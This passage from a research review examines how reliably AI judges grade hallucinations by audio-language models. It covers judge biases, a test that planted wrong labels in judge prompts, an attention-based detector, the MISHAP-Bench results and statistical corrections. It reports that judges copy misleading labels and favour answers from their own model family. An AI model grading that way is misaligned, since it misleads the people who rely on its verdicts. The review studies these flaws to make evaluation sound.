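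The judges did much better at ranking whole systems. For the SpeakBench test, Manakul and colleagues collected 508 human judgements of spoken replies from 13 voice assistants. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as three judges, one for content, one for speech quality and one for tone, and took a majority vote. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. On a second test, about the content of spoken replies, the correlation was 0.93 with GPT-4o-Audio as the judge.

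A ranking can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because errors that affect all systems about equally cancel out. The 0.91 is therefore encouraging for someone who wants to know which model hallucinates least, but it is weak evidence that a judge can be trusted on a particular answer. Manakul and colleagues conclude that the judges aren't good enough for every individual judgement about how speech sounds.

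The judges also showed two biases. When people had rated two replies as equally good, all the judges tended to prefer the longer one. Judges also tended to favour one position in a pair. When asked which of two clips was faster, GPT-4o-Audio picked the second clip in both orders for 49% of pairs. Position bias doesn't affect a judge that labels one answer at a time, but a preference for length could, since longer answers have more room for invented details.

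Background noise was less of a problem. With white noise nearly as loud as the speech, GPT-4o-Audio kept between 73% and 93% of its verdicts, depending on the original verdict. But these verdicts were about what a speaker said, so the result doesn't show that the model can detect a quiet sound such as a bird call.

### When the text contradicts the sound

A judge given both the recording and the description could use the description where it is complete and the recording elsewhere. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the two conflict.

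Six audio models had to name the emotion in each of 240 acted recordings, choosing from eight options. In one condition they also received a written description of the voice, which included a deliberately wrong emotion label attributed to a classifier.

| Judge | Accuracy from the recording alone | Accuracy with a wrong label added |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% |
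| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% |

The models did far better at identifying which of four languages a person was speaking. Four models scored at least 97% despite a wrong label. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge copies the label when it can't determine the answer from the audio. That is plausible, but the written description also contained a transcript, and most of the models could identify the language from the transcript without any audio. They may have rejected the wrong label because of the transcript rather than the sound.

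A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. It paired each recording with a wrong reference label and no written description, and varied where the label appeared in the prompt. For language, five of the six models repeated the wrong label no more often than chance, although one of the five seldom gave a readable answer. The exception, Audio Flamingo 3, repeated the wrong language in 89% of cases when the label appeared as a hint in the rubric, even though it could identify the language almost perfectly from the recording. For emotion, GPT-Audio repeated the wrong label 99% of the time when it was in the rubric and 45% of the time when it came after the question.

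This applies to groundedness more directly than anything else in the audits. A MISHAP-Bench rubric may state that any answer reporting a dog is hallucinated, and the knowledge prompt calls the description "a trusted account of what is in the clip". An audio model with the same instructions might hear the dog faintly and still follow the text. Its verdicts would then match the text judge's, and adding the recording would not help in the cases where it was needed.

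Park and colleagues also had the models compare two clips in both orders. Gemini 3 Flash usually chose the same clip both times, but Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time. Audio Flamingo 3 also chose the same position every time when asked which clip was cleaner, but it chose the right clip 95% of the time when asked to distinguish angry from neutral speech. A judge that passes a check on one task can therefore fail on another.

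### Loud, wordy and cheerful speech

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of speech quality by changing one property of a recording at a time. Five of the judges could compare two clips, and 15 people listened to a sample of the same comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons that the changed clip won, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Changed clip and alternative | Five judges, average | Human listeners |
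|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, or original volume | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Fuller wording, or concise wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy delivery, or neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad delivery, or neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Listeners liked the louder clips at least as much as the judges did. Huo and colleagues still count the judges' preference for louder clips as an error, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. The preference for fuller wording is more clearly specific to the judges. Padding the concise clip with silence or repeating it didn't make it win, so the judges weren't simply favoring longer clips.

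These judges rated the speech in the recording, whereas a groundedness judge rates a written answer about the recording, so a bias toward loud or happy voices wouldn't directly affect its verdicts. A bias toward fuller wording might, if it extended to written answers, because the doorbell answer that mentions the courier is fuller than the one that doesn't.

Even when a change in the recording altered a judge's verdict, the judge's explanation rarely mentioned the change and instead used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody". An audio-capable judge asked why it rejected a claim about birdsong may likewise give a fluent answer that doesn't show whether it heard the bird.

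### The same words in a different tone

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested more directly whether a judge listens to the recording. They used synthetic speech to produce the same sentence in two tones of voice, and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge heard one version and had to pick the reply that fitted it. Since the words were identical, a judge that relied on them alone would be right half the time.

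The best of 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when prompted to pay attention to emotion. The task was hard for people too, with a median score of 63%. On longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated, people scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while no model scored above 54.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better, scoring 91.0%, when it heard both versions of the single sentence and had to match each with its reply. It could evidently hear the difference in tone but often didn't use it when judging one recording. Miller and colleagues also looked only at cases where the model had correctly named the emotion and had chosen the right reply when given the emotion in writing. In these cases it still got 26% of the original judgements wrong.

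So a good score on a hearing test doesn't guarantee that a judge will use what it hears. The same method would work for groundedness. A researcher could mix a bark into the doorbell clip and have the judge grade the answer "A doorbell rings and a dog barks" against both the original and the mixed version. A judge that uses the audio should change its verdict from hallucinated to grounded when the bark is added. If it doesn't, its high agreement with people on other answers isn't evidence that it checked the sound.

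The models in these audits are older than Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest model in MISHAP-Bench, and more recent models may do better. The tests are practical to repeat for each candidate judge.

### Looking inside the model

*From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works without a separate judge. It examines what the model was processing when it named a sound by using attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

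Counting attention isn't enough. In Audio Flamingo 3, real and invented sounds received similar amounts of attention to the audio, but often at different points in the recording. The detector therefore checks whether those points contain anything like the sound the model named:

1. The model describes the clip, and the detector stores its attention weights and internal vectors.
2. The model's own language component, working without the audio, lists the sounds in the description and assigns each to a category in a fixed catalogue.
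3. For each sound, the detector finds the points in the recording that received the most attention, in each of several middle layers of the model.
4. It compares the internal vector at each point with a bank of vectors from written captions and retrieves the closest matches.
5. A point counts as one vote for the sound if any of the retrieved captions mentions the same category, or a broader or narrower one.
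6. If the sound gets fewer votes than a set threshold, the detector labels it hallucinated.

For one clip, the model reported flowing water and a bleating goat. The captions closest to the points for "water flows" supported the claim about water, but those closest to the points for "goat baas" didn't support the claim about the goat.

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on 500 clips per model from AudioSet Strong, a collection with detailed labels for sound events. Precision is the share of flagged sounds that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated sounds that the detector flagged. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

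| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 86% | 66% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60% | 62% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 43% | 73% | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The detector had a higher F1 than methods based on the model's uncertainty or total attention, for all three models and on a second dataset. But more than half of its alarms for Step-Audio 2 mini were false. The detector's kappas are well below the MISHAP-Bench judge's 0.797, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

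This method can't replace a judge for most of what MISHAP-Bench tests. It needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on Gemini. It also scores only named sounds that fit the catalogue, so it would miss a wrong date, an invented book or the claim that a speaker never mentions William.

The detector may, however, be able to separate mishearing from invention, which a judge reading the answer can't do. If a model's encoder represents a squeaky chime as something like a meow, the retrieved captions would probably mention cats and the detector would pass "a cat meows". If the model took the cat from the question, the captions shouldn't support it. Sun and colleagues didn't test this distinction. Their evaluation counts both errors as hallucinations, so some of the detector's misses may be sounds that the model misheard.

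### Speech, everyday sound and music

For claims about what someone said, a text judge with a good transcript is the better choice. The transcript shows whether the speaker names William, and a judge that hears the recording could only match it or introduce errors. A transcript doesn't capture tone of voice, but Miller and colleagues found that current models are unreliable at judging it too. If a benchmark asks about emotion or hesitation, adding human labels to the transcript would be safer than relying on a judge that hears the recording.

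Listening could help most with everyday sounds, because captions omit many of them. Suppose 100 answers each name a sound missing from the description, and 30 of those sounds are real. A strict text judge would fail all 100 answers, 30 of them wrongly. When Seth and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro directly about plausible but absent sounds, it accepted about 22% of them. At that rate it would wrongly pass about 15 of the 70 invented sounds. It would then make fewer mistakes than the text judge if it recognised just over half of the real ones.

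Whether this works would depend on how the request is worded. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 71% of plausible but absent sounds when the question presupposed them. At that rate, it would pass about 50 of the 70 invented sounds and do worse than the text judge even if it recognised every real sound. The listening model should therefore get only the recording and a neutral question, such as whether a bird is audible, without the rubric, the description or the original question. The text judge could grade each answer first, and the listening model could be used only when an answer fails because of a sound that the description doesn't mention. A person could then listen to a sample of the clips on which the two judges differ.

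Music is the hardest case for either kind of judge. All ten models in MISHAP-Bench hallucinated most often on music, so it is doubtful that they could judge music recordings reliably, and none of the judge studies above focused on music. A text judge can use the stroke and pitch labels for the mridangam clips to check claims about strokes and pitch, but little else. A song caption may mention the guitar and the mood but not the key or the bass line. Until someone tests a listening judge against trained musicians, it makes more sense to pay musicians for fuller descriptions, which people can check once and every later judge can use.

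## What does a model's hallucination rate tell us once the judge's errors are counted?

Soi and colleagues used their judge to grade ten models on MISHAP-Bench. The models hallucinated in 36.1% to 74.8% of their answers.

| Model | Context questions | Knowledge questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
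| Kimi-Audio | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 73.1% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 65.2% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

Every question was meant to mislead, so these rates don't predict how often a model makes something up in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models.

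All ten models did worst on music and best on speech. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, hallucinated in 54.4% of its answers about music and 14.7% of its answers about speech. The gap was wider on context questions, at 73.6% for music and 9.5% for speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model something explicit to check a question against, while music and everyday sounds take more interpretation.

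The table is already missing some newer models. Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). It released Gemini 4 Live, a model for real-time conversation, on 2 December, according to McNeal's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (2026). The team also didn't test Audio Flamingo Next or any OpenAI model. Newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less, since Qwen3-Omni hallucinated far more often than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni.

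### Two models with nearly the same rate

Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash are only 0.4 percentage points apart overall, but they make different mistakes.

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted premise | 49.3% | 55.9% |
| Absent premise | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| False negation | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Niche specifics | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| Unknowable provenance | 1.4% | 34.2% |
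| False authority | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| False premise | 54.6% | 25.8% |

When a user asks who recorded a clip of breaking glass, Qwen2.5-Omni almost never invents a name, while Gemini gives an unsupported answer roughly a third of the time. But if the question calls Alberta a US state, Gemini is much less likely than Qwen2.5-Omni to accept the error.

Gemini did better on five of the seven strategies but has the higher overall rate because the benchmark doesn't use the strategies equally often. The published rates imply that contradicted premises, one of Gemini's two weaker areas, make up nearly 60% of the context questions. If all seven strategies counted equally, Gemini would have the lower rate, at 32.3% against 35.0%.

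The stance labels, which come from the judge alone, show a similar contrast. On knowledge questions about music, the two models declined to answer at similar rates. When they answered, Gemini asserted specific facts more often and endorsed false premises less often than the other model.

### False alarms and misses

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it labels a grounded answer hallucinated, and in a miss, it labels a hallucinated answer grounded. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of grounded answers that it passes. Together they determine the rate a benchmark reports:

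observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, correcting Gemini's 36.5% for the judge's errors would give (0.365 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.265 ÷ 0.80, or 33.1%. For example, if 331 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the judge would catch 298 of them and wrongly flag 67 of the 669 grounded ones, for a total of 365, or 36.5%.

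"True" here means what the annotators would have said, so the correction can't remove mistakes that they share with the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether a judge overstates or understates the hallucination rate depends on the true rate. False alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare, because there are more grounded answers to flag wrongly, and misses matter most when hallucinations are common. A judge that correctly labels 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of grounded ones overstates low rates and understates high ones, so models appear more alike than they are.

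Soi and colleagues report agreement and kappa, but not sensitivity or specificity. The table shows how much the corrected rates depend on them.

| Model | Observed | Both 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36.5% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 39.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 50.6% | 44.4% | 56.9% |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 81.0% | 74.8% | 87.3% |

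For the sample as a whole, 0.90 is a reasonable guess for both sensitivity and specificity. The judge disagreed with people on 9.9% of the labelled answers, but its overall hallucination rate was close to theirs, so it must have made roughly as many false alarms as misses. About 58% of the answers were labelled hallucinated and 42% grounded, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.88.

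A cruder approach is to assume that every disagreement was the same kind of error. With the judge wrong on 9.9% of Gemini's answers, the true hallucination rate would be 26.6% if all the mistakes were false alarms and 46.4% if they were all misses. These limits assume that the judge errs as often on Gemini's answers as on the whole sample, but a judge that made only false alarms would probably err more often on Gemini's, because Gemini gives more grounded answers than most of the other models.

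### How precise the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Apart from a small-sample adjustment, Lee and colleagues calculate the 95% margin of error as:

margin = 1.96 × √(o(1 − o) ÷ n + t² × s(1 − s) ÷ h + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c) ÷ g) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here o is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge has graded n answers, and people have labelled h answers as hallucinated and g as grounded.

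Suppose 580 of the 1,000 labelled answers are hallucinated and 420 are grounded, and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. Gemini's corrected rate would then be 33.1%, plus or minus about 2.8 points. Most of that margin comes from the human labels, so having the judge grade more answers would barely reduce it. Labelling more grounded answers would help most, because Gemini's answers are mainly grounded. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first to find out which kind of label to collect more of.

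Researchers already use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The study then used these values to correct the rates for the full set of 65,704 pairs. This assumes that both values stay constant across the full set, which the paper states as a limitation.

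### One correction may not fit every model

That assumption fails within MISHAP-Bench. Qwen2.5-Omni's observed rate on unknowable provenance was 1.4%. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.90, the formula gives a true rate of −10.8%, which is impossible. A judge that flags only 1.4% of a set of answers can't be wrongly flagging as many as 10% of the grounded ones. The same formula converts MiMo-Audio's 95.2% on invented sources to 106.5%, which is also impossible. The judge must be considerably more accurate on these answers than on average, and therefore less accurate on some others.

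Comparisons between models become unreliable if the judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having two text models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer exam questions in biology and maths. Two judge models decided whether each answer was right. Because the correct answers were known, Fiedler could compare the judges' results with the true difference in accuracy between the two models.

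The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. A negative number means that Gemma appeared to be behind.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Standard correction, shared | Separate correction for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
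| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges put it well behind. Using one sensitivity and specificity for both models made the error worse, because the judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The separate correction in the last column does better. It starts from human labels for the model in question and uses the judge to refine them:

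corrected rate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on new answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

When the judge is less reliable, the weight λ is smaller and the result depends mostly on the human labels. This method still overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about ten points.

The judges in this experiment were weaker than the one in MISHAP-Bench. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the standard correction, ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, compared with about 0.80 for MISHAP-Bench. A similar mismatch between models would therefore distort MISHAP-Bench's results less. But the maths results show that a judge can make two models that perform equally well appear clearly different.

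### Which differences are large enough to trust

The 0.4-point gap between Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini is too small to rank them. Even with a perfect judge, sampling 12,000 questions would give each rate a margin of error of about 0.9 points. A slight difference in the judge's error rates on the two models could also reverse their order. If it wrongly flagged 11% of Gemini's grounded answers and 10% of Qwen2.5-Omni's, the one-point difference would add more than 0.6 points to Gemini's rate.

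Audio-aware decoding has much larger effects on some models. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, in which a model scores each possible next word twice, once with the recording and once without it. The method then subtracts the second score from a more heavily weighted first score, which favours words that the recording made more likely.

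| Model | Without audio-aware decoding | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 56.0% | −18.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 32.8% | −17.7 |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3% | 43.6% | −17.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2% | 48.9% | −15.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6% | 54.3% | −9.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6% | 49.0% | −4.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8% | 68.5% | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 35.9% | −0.2 |

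Judge error is an unlikely explanation for the drop in Kimi-Audio's hallucination rate from 50.5% to 32.8%. If the method had changed nothing and the judge still wrongly flagged 10% of grounded answers, its sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to about 55% to produce the lower rate. That would be a large change for answers from the same model to the same questions. If the judge's accuracy stayed the same, its errors would have made the improvement look smaller, and the true drop would be about 22 points rather than the measured 17.7.

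Some of the improvement could still come from models declining more often, not from better answers.

The choice of scoring also changes which models seem to benefit from audio-aware decoding. Lin and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of audio perception from 69.6% to 82.7%, but Audio Flamingo 3's only from 74.2% to 76.8%. On MISHAP-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 improved by 15.3 points, while Qwen2.5-Omni hardly changed.

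A likely reason is that many of Qwen2.5-Omni's mistakes in the multiple-choice tests were refusals, guesses or claims that it had received no audio. The method often turned these into correct answers, which raises accuracy. But a refusal already counts as grounded on MISHAP-Bench, so replacing it with a correct answer can't lower the hallucination rate. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's mistakes were confident assertions. Replacing one of those with "I can't tell" lowers the hallucination rate but doesn't improve accuracy.

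### A Qwen judge grading Qwen models

The judge in MISHAP-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B, comes from the same family as Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. Audio Flamingo 3 and Step-Audio 2 mini are also built on a Qwen language model. The judge may therefore be more lenient towards these models, which make up half of the table. Soi and colleagues didn't test for this.

The results show no obvious advantage for the five related models, which have an average hallucination rate of 57.9%, compared with 54.1% for the other five. But the related models may in fact hallucinate more, in which case a lenient judge would make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

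Research on text models suggests that judges may favor answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between answers from the same four families. A judge may pick its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when the Qwen judge chose and 54.4% when the other three judges did. All four families had higher win rates with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

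Judge models may favour their own answers more when choosing between two answers than when grading one at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this bias was weaker when judges applied yes-or-no criteria, but it didn't disappear. A program could check some of the criteria, such as whether a reply avoids commas. When a reply failed one of these, the largest Qwen judge was 30% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had written it than if an unrelated model had. On coding problems, the same judge showed no clear preference for its own answers.

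*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) is closer to MISHAP-Bench in subject, since its judges decide whether answers stick to a supplied document. These judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses to child-safety risks, also found that judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses.

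Other studies found no such bias in Qwen judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78 points less favourable to Qwen's output than the other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores to remove real differences in quality and found no detectable family preference for Qwen3. The bias seems to vary with the task and the judge, so none of these figures can be used to correct for it in MISHAP-Bench.

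A judge bias of a few points could easily change the order of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini, but it couldn't explain the 38-point gap between Gemini and MiMo-Audio. The bias also matters less in comparisons between two versions of one model, as with audio-aware decoding, because the judge is equally related to both.

Soi and colleagues could check for favouritism by using the labels they already have to count the judge's false alarms and misses separately for related and unrelated models. The margin of error on the difference in false-alarm rates would be about six points, so this check could reveal a large bias but not a small one. They could also have a judge from another model family grade the same answers. If Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate rose under the new judge while the unrelated models' rates stayed the same, that would suggest favouritism. Human annotators could then label the answers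 on which the judges disagreed to show which judge was right.
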